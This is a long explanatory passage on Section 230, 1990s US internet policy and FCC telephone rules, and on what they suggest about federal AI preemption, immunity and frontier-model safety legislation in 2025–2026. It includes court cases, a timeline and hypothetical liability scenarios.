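# Section 230 and 1990s Internet Policy as a Precedent for AI Regulation

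## Why does 1990s internet policy come up in debates about AI law?

In the 1990s the United States mostly declined to write new rules for businesses on the internet. Congress went further in 1996 by passing Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230), which shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. If a user posts a libel on a message board, the victim can sue the user but usually not the company that runs the board. The following year the Clinton administration published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, a policy statement that gave private business the lead in developing online trade. American companies went on to build many of the world's largest online services. Some later faced accusations of harming children and spreading disinformation, and by then Section 230 had proved very hard to change.

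People who want restraint in regulating AI cite the internet as the case where restraint worked, while their opponents cite it as the case where Congress acted before it understood the industry and then could not undo what it had done. In June 2025 the Senate was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers had opposed in letters, according to a floor speech in the Congressional Record (2025). The moratorium failed, but by September 2026 senators were negotiating a draft bill that would also override state AI laws and would place a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

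### The timing problem

The standard statement of this difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, from the British scholar David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains that avoiding a technology's unwanted effects requires someone to know that the technology does or will do harm, and someone to be able to change it. These conditions are seldom met at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Collingridge writes in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

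His example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. The problems are now well known, but changing the car means changing many other things that have grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that revisits the dilemma, adds a political reason why late change is difficult, which is that a widely used technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it as it is. A legal rule can do the same. Critics of Section 230 are concerned about lock-in, where a rule or a market position becomes hard to change because others have built on it, and they mean the statute at least as much as the websites.

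Collingridge responded to the dilemma by advising people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake shows up quickly and is easy to reverse. He did not conclude that control is hopeless at any date, as the dilemma taken literally would imply. Genus and Stirling find that writers on responsible innovation have taken up this advice but undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open. In legislation, the nearest equivalent to an easily corrected decision is probably a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A House draft of June 2026 included a similar time limit. It would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

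Croy objected that the advice to keep decisions reversible gives no guidance in a particular case without some ability to predict. Reversibility costs money, and how much is worth spending depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which Collingridge said nobody can know at the start. Croy's answer was that for most technologies, what people know falls somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so the useful task is to find out how much they can predict.

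Past efforts to manage technological risks have succeeded more often than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes many successes, mostly of two kinds. In some, the technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, as with pollutants from a new industrial process. In others, such as civil aviation, a fairly small number of competent organizations could build precaution into their equipment and routines. According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, or when they come from broad and poorly defined capabilities. Social media fits the first description and general-purpose AI fits both, which may be why the dilemma comes up so often in writing about AI. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) calls managing the risks of advanced AI a classic case of the dilemma, and *Architecture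 Without an Architect* (2026), on global AI governance, uses it to frame the question of when to act.

### Two lessons from the same decade

In the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, the committee's chair, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, uses 1990s internet policy to argue for restraint. He says that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993, that America then chose a light touch while Europe required prior approval, and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. He credits the shale boom as well as technology, so even by his account internet policy explains only part of the gap. The policy analyst Will Rinehart praises the July 1997 Framework in similar terms in *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed, and Not for the Better* (2024), and the R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution* (2024) recommends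 the late 1990s as a model for AI policy.

Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, draws the opposite lesson. He told the Senate in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) that in 1996, 7% of Americans had access to the internet and Google did not exist. Congress gave legal protection to an industry whose future it could not foresee, and that protection was nearly impossible to remove once the industry had matured.

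These two accounts are compatible as history. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) include both in one paragraph of *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, writing that the exemption from liability is widely thought to have made the modern internet possible, and that it also let platforms become sources of disinformation and of mental health risks for children. The two camps disagree about how much of the internet's growth depended on the policy, and whether a different policy could have kept the growth and avoided more of the harm.

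### Forbearance, immunity and preemption

"Light-touch regulation" can refer to three different policies, and people arguing about the precedent often switch between them. Forbearance means that a government chooses not to impose new duties on an industry, while existing law still applies. Immunity removes liability that ordinary law would or might impose. Preemption means that federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject. The 1997 Framework was mainly forbearance. Section 230 grants immunity and also preempts inconsistent state law.

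A hypothetical case shows why the difference matters. A woman asks a company's health chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. The chatbot answers that she can, and she ends up in hospital. A statute in her state requires developers to test health chatbots for such errors and lets injured patients sue developers that did not.

Under forbearance, Congress adds no law, so no federal rule required anyone to check the chatbot before its release. The error may therefore have been more likely to reach her, but she can still sue, both for negligence under her state's ordinary law and under the testing statute. Schonander and MacCarthy note that real plaintiffs are already suing AI companies under ordinary law for defamation and wrongful death, and that one suit has settled.

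Her right to sue may protect her less than it seems to, though. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 paper by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes American software liability as poorly defined. License agreements and private settlements resolve many disputes, so courts have left basic questions about negligence open. The principle that existing law still applies protects people only where that law is settled.

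If Congress gave AI companies immunity from liability for what their models tell users, the judge would dismiss her negligence claim without asking whether the company was careless. Her claim under the testing statute would fail too, because a state cannot impose liability that federal law has removed. She would also be worse off than the libel victim on the message board, who could at least sue the person who wrote the post. The company's own product produced the words she was given, and there may be nobody else to sue.

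With preemption, everything depends on which state laws the federal statute displaces:

- If it displaces only state laws written specifically for AI, she loses the claim under the testing statute and keeps the negligence claim.
- If it also reaches the state's general law of negligence, she loses both. Unless Congress has created a federal remedy in their place, she is where immunity would have left her.
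- If it is floor preemption, which displaces weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones standing, the testing statute survives as long as it protects her better than the federal rule does.

Carson treats preemption and immunity as the same thing. In *A New Section 230* (2025), he called the preemption of state AI laws a second version of Section 230, and in his 2026 testimony he said that the preemption proposals offered up to then were really a federal immunity. That is accurate for a law that eliminates state negligence claims without replacing them, but less so for one that preserves them. The proposals have varied.

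The five-year moratorium that Cruz negotiated with Senator Marsha Blackburn in 2025 exempted generally applicable laws and the common law (the body of rules, including negligence, that judges develop case by case), but only so far as they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect* that injured people would first have to prove that their claim did not overburden the company. On her reading, the hospitalized woman could still sue for negligence, but she would have to prove this before any court looked at the facts.

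The leading House bill of 2026, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has a clearer exception. It would bar new state obligations on AI developers in three areas but preserve generally applicable law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so her negligence claim would probably go ahead as usual.

### Frontier AI and the move from promise to law

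Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the current debate concerns severe risks from these models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for such risks and responding to what it finds.

Frameworks of this kind began as self-regulation, meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces for itself without being legally required to. Leading developers made voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, rates these commitments as the weakest in institutional design. The companies define the risks, choose the tests and can revise their promises without anyone else's agreement. They also compete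 with each other, so a company that spends heavily on safety takes on a cost that its rivals can avoid.

Frank doubts that joining a voluntary scheme means much, and cites a federal program for sharing information about cyber threats. Many businesses signed up, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few of them had shared anything useful. He concludes that good-faith efforts by AI companies should not rule out binding requirements.

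Deciding when to introduce such requirements again raises the Collingridge dilemma. A legislature that acts now may write tests into law before anyone knows which tests matter. If it waits, it will know more, but by then the companies may have dropped the practice or become strong enough to block the law. A legislature can't try both and compare the results, so people look for an earlier case. The internet is an obvious one because it was a fast-growing industry with many uses in the same country, the government deliberately held back, and there are now thirty years of results. In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) argues that social media and generative AI both had large inflows of money and limited, late regulation, though she calls the analogy imperfect. Similar growth in two industries is also weak evidence that the same policy suits both.

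Some legislatures are no longer waiting to regulate AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a safety bill for frontier models that Illinois lawmakers passed in 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department 180 days to set minimum requirements for frontier safety frameworks, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. Leaving the details to an agency reduces the risk of acting too early, because an agency can usually amend a rule more easily than Congress can amend a statute.

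A single bill can therefore end forbearance and preempt the states. The sponsors' June draft, the Great American AI Act, did both. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of the state laws it would override.

### Timeline

The dates from December 2025 onward come mainly from Broadband Breakfast. The date of the FRONTIER Act comes from Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

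| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The Clinton administration announces the Clipper Chip |
| 1996 | Congress passes Section 230 |
| July 1997 | The Clinton administration publishes the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce |
| 1997 | A federal appeals court decides *Zeran v. America Online* |
| 1998 | Congress passes the Internet Tax Freedom Act and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act |
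| 2016 | Congress makes the ban on internet access taxes permanent |
| 2018 | Congress narrows Section 230 |
| 2022 | The European Union adopts the Digital Services Act |
| July 2023 | AI developers make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| October 2023 | Britain's Online Safety Act becomes law |
| May 2024 | AI developers make further commitments at the Seoul summit |
| July 2025 | The Senate strikes out the proposed moratorium on state AI laws |
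| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws |
| March 20, 2026 | The White House publishes its legislative framework for AI |
| June 4, 2026 | Roll Call reports the draft Great American AI Act |
| July 1, 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a policy statement that addresses preemption |
| July 23, 2026 | House members propose the FRONTIER Act |
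| September 14, 2026 | Stan reports the Senate's draft AI bill |
| November 19, 2026 | Trahan calls for floor preemption in the FRONTIER Act |

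## What does Section 230 protect, and how did courts define its reach?

Congress passed Section 230 to address a problem in libel law, which covers false written statements that damage someone's reputation. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable as if it had written the words itself, because its editors choose what goes in. A bookstore or library is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that something it carried was libelous. Lawyers call the newspaper a publisher and the bookstore a distributor. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor.

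### Two rulings about bulletin boards

The Southern District of New York gave the first answer in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). CompuServe sold access to a large collection of forums and databases. One forum carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about broadcast journalism that had called a competitor a "start-up scam". CompuServe had hired an outside firm to run the forum, and that firm contracted with Rumorville's publisher, who uploaded each issue straight to subscribers before CompuServe could read it. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or newsstand and held that it could be liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to Internet Library, a collection of case summaries. The plaintiffs lost because they had no evidence that it did.

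In Phrack's *The CompuServe Case* (1992), Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the decision as a possible model for other courts. He noted in passing that its reasoning applied to services where users post freely, and so not to Prodigy.

Prodigy competed with CompuServe and sold itself as a family service. It had at least two million subscribers, who posted 60,000 messages a day. The company published content guidelines, ran software that screened messages for offensive language, and recruited "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its Money Talk board accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of criminal fraud in a share offering. The firm sued for $200 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission had investigated the firm, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's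 *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace* (1995).

In May 1995 Justice Stuart Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher (decision reprinted in the newsletter Computer underground Digest, 1995). He agreed that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores, but found that Prodigy had exercised editorial control, though incomplete, by choosing to delete messages for offensiveness and bad taste.

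This gave online services an odd incentive not to moderate, because a company that removed some offensive messages became legally responsible for all the ones it missed, while a company that read nothing was protected like a bookstore. Ain had considered this objection and thought that if people wanted a moderated service, the market would compensate the company for the extra legal risk. That might have been true of a small service with a few hundred posts a day, but it is hard to see how anyone could have priced the risk at Prodigy's volume.

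Ain decided only that Prodigy was a publisher and that the Board Leader was its agent. As a trial judge, Ain also could not bind other courts. Later accounts tend to overstate the ruling. SCOTUSblog's *Court agrees to hear nine new cases*, for example, says the New York court held the service liable for a defamatory statement, but Stratton Oakmont would still have had to prove its libel claim. It dropped the suit that October, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). By then, the House had already adopted the amendment that became Section 230.

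### What the statute provides

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the amendment in 1995 as the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act. Congress later put its language into the Telecommunications Act of 1996, as EFF's *Section 230* (2019) recounts. The central provision, subsection (c)(1), is a 26-word sentence that forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

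Courts have turned this sentence into a three-part test. A defendant has the protection if:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service, a term that covers almost any website or app;
- the plaintiff's claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the material; and
- someone else provided that material.

Most disputes concern the second and third parts. Judges decide the second by looking at the legal duty behind a claim, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Otherwise, plaintiffs could avoid the statute by relabeling libel claims as negligence.

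The third part depends on who counts as an information content provider. The statute, as reprinted in Open Casebook's *OIL Casebook Topic VII*, defines one as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Because of the words "in part", two parties can be responsible for the same post, and a company that helped create what its user posted can lose its protection. The same words make it uncertain whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes.

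Subsection (c)(2) deals with Prodigy's situation more directly. It protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material. Together, the two provisions let a company leave a post up or take it down with little risk of liability. Congress did not make (c)(1) protection depend on how much a company moderates, so a company that never removes anything has the same protection under that provision as one that employs thousands of moderators.

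Section 230 originally had exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law and communications privacy law, and in 2018 Congress added one for certain sex-trafficking claims. States may enforce laws that are consistent with the section, but "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state laws. Because of the intellectual property exception, Section 230 does not protect services from copyright claims. Congress created a separate notice-and-takedown system for those in 1998. Under that system, a service keeps its protection only if it removes infringing material once told of it, so a film studio can put legal pressure on a website by sending it a letter.

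### Zeran and the end of liability on notice

In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997), a Fourth Circuit case, Kenneth Zeran sued AOL over its handling of defamatory posts. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts, but he could not change his number because he ran a business from home. He called AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but more posts appeared over the following days. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the first post on air, and death threats followed. Zeran never identified the author, which he blamed on AOL's poor records.

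Zeran argued that Section 230(c)(1) only stops courts from treating a service as a publisher. He said that AOL was a distributor and that it knew about the posts after his first call.

Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson rejected this. He reasoned that libel law treats a distributor as a type of publisher held to a more lenient standard, so a rule that protects publishers also protects distributors. He also thought that liability on notice would defeat the statute's purpose. According to the full opinion in Open Casebook, a service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgment. Because it would risk liability only by leaving the post up, it would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about, and people could easily silence their critics by alleging libel. A company that looked for bad posts would also learn of more of them, which would bring back the penalty for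 moderating.

Wilkinson's prediction of how companies would behave is persuasive, but his reading of the statute is easier to dispute. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a 1998 article, argued that he had found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision that Congress wrote to encourage the screening of adult content. His reading does have support in the statute, which lists among its goals a free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". A better objection is that Congress may well have meant "publisher" in a narrower sense that excludes distributors, because it was responding to a decision in which Ain had used the two terms as opposites. Justice Clarence Thomas raised the distinction in a 2020 statement, and the Texas Supreme Court considered his argument in 2021 but kept to the prevailing view.

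Nearly every court has followed *Zeran* in holding that Section 230 bars distributor liability. When a California appeals court tried to keep that liability, the California Supreme Court reversed it in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, treating *Zeran* as the leading case.

Wyden and Cox also favor a broad reading. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) reports that both have endorsed a later opinion under which courts should decide close cases in the service's favor. That is some evidence of what they intended, but courts give limited weight to what legislators say years after a vote, and hundreds of other members voted for the bill. The better argument for Zeran may be that Congress has amended the section since 1997 and never restored liability on notice.

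The Zeran ruling went well beyond fixing the Prodigy problem. Congress could have fixed that by treating moderated services like CompuServe, liable only for posts they knew about. Under the ruling, AOL could have ignored Zeran's calls and left the posts up indefinitely without being liable.

### Where courts found limits

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled on Roommates.com, a site for people seeking shared housing. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, choosing from answers it supplied, and used those answers to filter listings. Fair-housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that a service helps to develop content, and so loses its Section 230 protection, when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so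 by requiring the answers. It kept its protection for what users wrote in an open comment box.

Lemmon v. Snap (2021) involved a different kind of claim, based on product design. Snapchat offered a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. Several young men died in a crash after driving at more than 100 miles an hour, and parents alleged that Snap knew users believed the app would reward them for reaching that speed. The Ninth Circuit allowed the suit because it rested on a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have removed the filter without reading or deleting any messages.

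Plaintiffs have since described many other harms as design defects, with mixed results. The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) restates that Section 230 bars a claim if the duty it asserts would require a company to monitor what other people post. The same court's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) upheld the dismissal of a suit over anti-Rohingya posts that the plaintiffs said had incited violence against them in Myanmar. They had alleged that Meta designed Facebook to encourage such content, but the court held that their claims still treated Meta as the publisher of that content.

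Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify, because a user writes the post and the company decides who sees it. In Gonzalez v. Google, the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether Section 230 covers "targeted recommendations" or only traditional editorial functions, such as deciding whether to display something (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2022). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks, said that YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. In May 2023 the Court sent the case back without ruling on Section 230. It had just held in a companion case, Twitter v. Taamneh, that similar allegations did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the family's suit appeared to fail however the Court interpreted Section 230.

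The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, did decide whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The judges noted that the Supreme Court had recently described a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression. They reasoned that if a recommendation is TikTok's own speech, it is not information provided by someone else, and Section 230 does not apply.

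This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Zeran, which protects services when they choose what to display, as publishers have always done. If that choice made other people's words the company's own, Section 230 would protect very little. The statute's definitions also include software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which fairly describes a recommendation system. Wyden and Cox told the Supreme Court in Gonzalez that the section covers recommendations, and the Second and Fourth Circuits have ruled that way. For now, whether it does depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

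### A defense, not an immunity from suit

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of August 10, 2026, in the California case against Meta, concerned when a company can appeal. Thousands of lawsuits before federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allege that social media companies encouraged addictive behavior in young users. The plaintiffs include state attorneys general, school districts and individuals. Juries returned the first verdicts in this wave of litigation in 2026. Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 barred some of the claims, but she let others proceed. Meta and TikTok appealed immediately.

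A party usually has to wait until the whole case is over to appeal. The collateral order doctrine makes an exception for a few rulings that a later appeal could not correct, so whether a defendant can appeal early may depend on whether it has an immunity from suit or a defense to liability. An immunity from suit is a right not to go through a trial, and a defendant who is tried has lost that right even if the jury finds in its favor. A defense to liability is only a right not to be held liable, which an appeals court can still enforce after the trial.

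Meta relied on the clause about state law, which bars the imposition of liability and separately provides that no cause of action may be brought. Meta argued that the second phrase must therefore stop the lawsuit itself. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen responded that the phrase about causes of action might cover suits for court orders instead of damages, while the phrase about liability might cover penalties from state agencies. Or Congress may have repeated itself to be safe. The House version lacked the clause, and the committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills called its changes "minor modifications", an unlikely description of adding an immunity from suit. Nguyen also pointed to statutes in which Congress had explicitly granted such an immunity. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

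Techdirt objects that she has the history wrong. It cites Jeff Kosseff, the author of a book about Section 230, who says the committee added the sentence deliberately to make clear it wanted to preempt litigation. The Fourth Circuit has also written that the section protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". But Techdirt concedes that none of the earlier decisions it cites had squarely held that a company may appeal at once. The panel probably had the better argument on that narrow question, since the Supreme Court normally requires an explicit guarantee against trial, which Section 230 lacks. Kosseff's history shows that Congress wanted to stop lawsuits, but a defense that ends them on a motion to dismiss would also do that.

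The dispute is largely about legal costs. A company that wins on a motion to dismiss pays for little more than the legal briefs, because the case ends before the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. A company that wins after a trial may have spent millions. In the 2008 Roommates.com opinion, Judge Alex Kozinski warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Roommates.com eventually won, but only after four more years of litigation, Techdirt notes. Meta can afford to litigate for years, but a small forum might delete a lawful post to avoid the expense.

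Section 230 has protected defendants less quickly and less reliably than its supporters suggest. Ardia's *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, a study of court decisions from the section's first thirteen years, found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defense and that courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defense.

Under the August ruling, companies can still move to dismiss a case and ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early. Meta sought that permission in one part of the litigation, but Gonzalez Rogers refused. Companies in the Ninth Circuit cannot appeal as of right before trial when they think a judge has wrongly denied the Section 230 defense. That limit matters most where the law is unsettled. Gonzalez Rogers said she was skeptical of the claims that the companies had failed to warn users, but she let them continue for the time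 being, partly because the law on Section 230 was changing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the plaintiffs, noted in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the appeals court did not decide whether the section bars the addiction claims. Four days after the ruling, MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that Meta had asked the Supreme Court to review a similar case from Nevada.

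### One post under four rules

Suppose a user of a local message board writes that a dentist reuses needles. The claim is false, and she loses patients. The company that runs the board has posting rules and employees who remove abusive posts, but no employee has seen this one. The dentist sends the company a letter with proof that the post is false, and the company does nothing.

| Law applied | Company's position before the letter | Company's position after the letter |
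|---|---|---|
| Cubby (1991) | Not liable, because it had no reason to know | Can be liable |
| Stratton Oakmont (1995) | Can be liable, because it moderates the board | Can be liable |
| Zeran (1997) | Not liable | Not liable |
| Late 2026 | Not liable | Not liable |

The dentist can sue the author under all four, if she can find him. The Cubby row holds only if a court would treat a moderated board as a distributor, which Ain refused to do.

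By late 2026 she would have more possible arguments if the company had done more than host the post. If the board made reviewers choose from a list of accusations that included reusing needles, she could argue under Roommates.com that the company helped create the libel. If its algorithm had recommended the post to every patient in town, she might have a claim in Philadelphia but probably not in San Francisco. A design claim like the one in Lemmon would be difficult anywhere, because the words themselves hurt her and the company could have prevented that only by checking what its users wrote. If a judge in San Francisco wrongly allowed one of these claims, the company would normally have to defend the whole case before an appeals court could correct the mistake.

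## How light was American internet policy in the 1990s?

Section 230 covered only one part of 1990s internet policy. For the rest, supporters of restraint usually cite the Framework for Global Electronic Commerce of July 1, 1997, in which the Clinton administration promised to leave new online businesses mostly alone. But those businesses reached their customers over telephone lines that the federal government had regulated for decades, and in 1996 Congress had made it a crime to display indecent material online where minors could see it.

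### The 1997 Framework

The White House set out five principles:

1. The private sector should lead. Governments should encourage self-regulation, and private organizations should arrange common standards where possible.
2. Governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce, including unnecessary new regulations, taxes and tariffs.
3. Where government has to be involved, it should aim for a legal environment that is predictable, minimal, consistent and simple.
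4. Governments should recognize the internet's unique qualities, and should not assume that sixty years of rules for telephones, radio and television fit it.
5. The law of online commerce should follow consistent principles across state and national borders, so that results do not depend on where the buyer or seller lives.

The Framework favored restraint partly because technology and business models were changing so fast that a new rule would probably be out of date before it took effect, especially if it was written for one technology. The administration also wanted to head off other governments early. Foreign countries were considering taxes, licensing and limits on content, and American states were considering taxes.

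The same officials wanted government to do a good deal. They asked every state to adopt uniform legislation on electronic contracts, and other countries to follow similar principles. They promised a bill to implement two copyright treaties from December 1996, which extended protection for digital works. They opposed detailed rules on electronic payments for the time being, but thought government might later have to protect consumers and keep payment systems sound. They promoted encryption systems with recoverable keys, and legislation on when police could obtain the keys. They preferred self-regulation on privacy, but warned they would reconsider if it failed.

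President Clinton gave federal agencies 13 numbered orders in the White House's *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). Six had twelve-month deadlines. None placed a duty directly on an online business. Most directed officials to negotiate with other governments or support private efforts, and one directed the government's purchasing agency to offer four million items in its online store. The administration held back from regulating internet companies, but it was active in other ways. The orders bound only the executive branch, and Congress had its own views on internet policy.

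### What Congress proposed and passed

The law professor Benkler (2000), in *Net Regulation*, searched a legal database for every bill and law that used "internet", "electronic commerce", "world wide web" or a few related terms. He found 761 bills and resolutions, of which Congress adopted 62.

| Congress | Years | Introduced | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101st | 1989–90 | 15 | 3 |
| 102nd | 1991–92 | 23 | 4 |
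| 103rd | 1993–94 | 34 | 3 |
| 104th | 1995–96 | 66 | 5 |
| 105th | 1997–98 | 275 | 29 |
| 106th (first session) | 1999 | 348 | 18 |

About three-quarters of the adopted measures date from 1997 to 1999, so Congress became much more active while the administration was urging governments to hold back.

Benkler acknowledged that the method is crude. It gives a bill requiring boxing associations to publish their rankings online as much weight as the Telecommunications Act of 1996. It leaves out federal agencies and the states, and misses laws that affected the internet without naming it. He included bills that had no chance of passing because he wanted to know what members of Congress and their constituents thought worth regulating.

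He sorted the measures into three clusters. In the first, Congress used the internet for older public purposes, such as education and access to government documents. Almost all the bills before 1995 were of this kind. The second was about building the network, through research funding and rules for telephone and cable companies. The third was about control over information, including pornography, privacy, encryption, copyright and domain names.

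Benkler saw the laws in the third cluster as Congress choosing replacements for arrangements that new technology had upset. Magazine sellers, broadcasters and cinema owners, for example, had been able to keep pornography away from children, but an online publisher could reach a child without going through any of them.

Benkler counts all three clusters as regulation, because how a government funds and wires a network affects who can speak to whom. That definition is reasonable but broader than what most people have in mind when they ask whether policy was light, since it includes laws that restrict nobody, such as one that pays for school internet connections. The total of 761 is therefore better evidence of how much attention Congress gave the internet than of how much it tried to restrict it.

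### The telephone rules underneath the internet

Most households that went online in the 1990s used a modem, which dialed an internet provider over an ordinary phone line. The local telephone company owned that line and could have used its control to take over the market for internet access. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, had made this difficult through three proceedings called the Computer Inquiries.

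The FCC opened the first Computer Inquiry in 1966, three years before researchers connected the first computers of the network that became the internet. As the FCC lawyer Oxman (1999) explains in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet*, one of the inquiry's two questions was whether companies that processed data over phone lines should be regulated as common carriers, which must serve all customers on fair terms. In 1971 the FCC decided against it because the market was already competitive.

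The second question was how to treat telephone companies that sold data services themselves. Such a company might overcharge rivals for lines, delay their repairs, or use its profits from telephone calls to undercut them. The FCC therefore required telephone companies to run their data businesses through separate affiliates and to treat competitors no worse than those affiliates.

In the second inquiry, which ended in 1980, the FCC distinguished "basic" service, which only moves information, from "enhanced" service, in which a computer stores or changes it. A phone call is basic, while voicemail and internet access are enhanced. The FCC regulated only basic service. In the third inquiry, in 1986, it stopped requiring separate affiliates and instead required each telephone company to list every network function that its own data business used and offer the same functions to rivals. Enforcement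 was imperfect. Data companies complained that telephone companies were withholding functions, and a federal appeals court twice threw out parts of the new rules.

The FCC also opened the network to other companies' equipment. AT&T had forbidden its customers to attach anything it had not supplied, and the FCC once upheld a ban on a cup that fit over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The FCC reversed its approach in the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, and in the 1970s it wrote technical standards for devices that connect to the phone network. Oxman thinks the internet probably could not have developed without those standards.

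Manufacturers still needed permission under these standards. Werbach (2005) points out in *The Federal Computer Commission* that *Carterfone* moved decisions about equipment from a private monopoly to a government agency. Manufacturers had to register their devices, and at first only the FCC could approve a registration. Modem makers had much more freedom than AT&T would have given them, but for years they needed a regulator's approval.

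Another FCC decision, from 1983, kept internet access cheap. Long-distance companies had to pay local telephone companies an access charge for every minute of a call. The FCC exempted data services from these charges and let them buy ordinary business lines instead. Even a charge of one cent a minute would have cost a provider about $18 a month for a customer who spent an hour a day online. In the late 1990s providers typically charged about $20 a month for unlimited use, a price they could hardly have offered without the exemption.

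By 1999 more than 6,000 companies offered dial-up access, and over 95% of Americans could choose among at least four. Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where people paid by the minute for the local call to their provider and used the internet much less. The comparison gives his own agency slightly too much credit, because Americans generally paid nothing extra for a local call. Without that pricing, the exemption alone would not have given them unlimited access at a flat price.

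Oxman calls this history "unregulation" and Werbach calls it effective regulation, but they agree on most of the facts. Internet providers needed few rules of their own because the companies whose lines they used were already under strict ones, so "unregulation" fairly describes how the FCC treated the providers but is misleading about the system they depended on. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, similarly concluded that the FCC may not have invented the internet but certainly contributed to its success.

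The FCC did not extend the system to cable. In early 1999 it twice declined to regulate internet access over cable lines, preferring to watch how the market developed. This was closer to what people now mean by a light touch, because the FCC left alone both the owners of the lines and the companies that used them.

### The attempt to ban indecent speech

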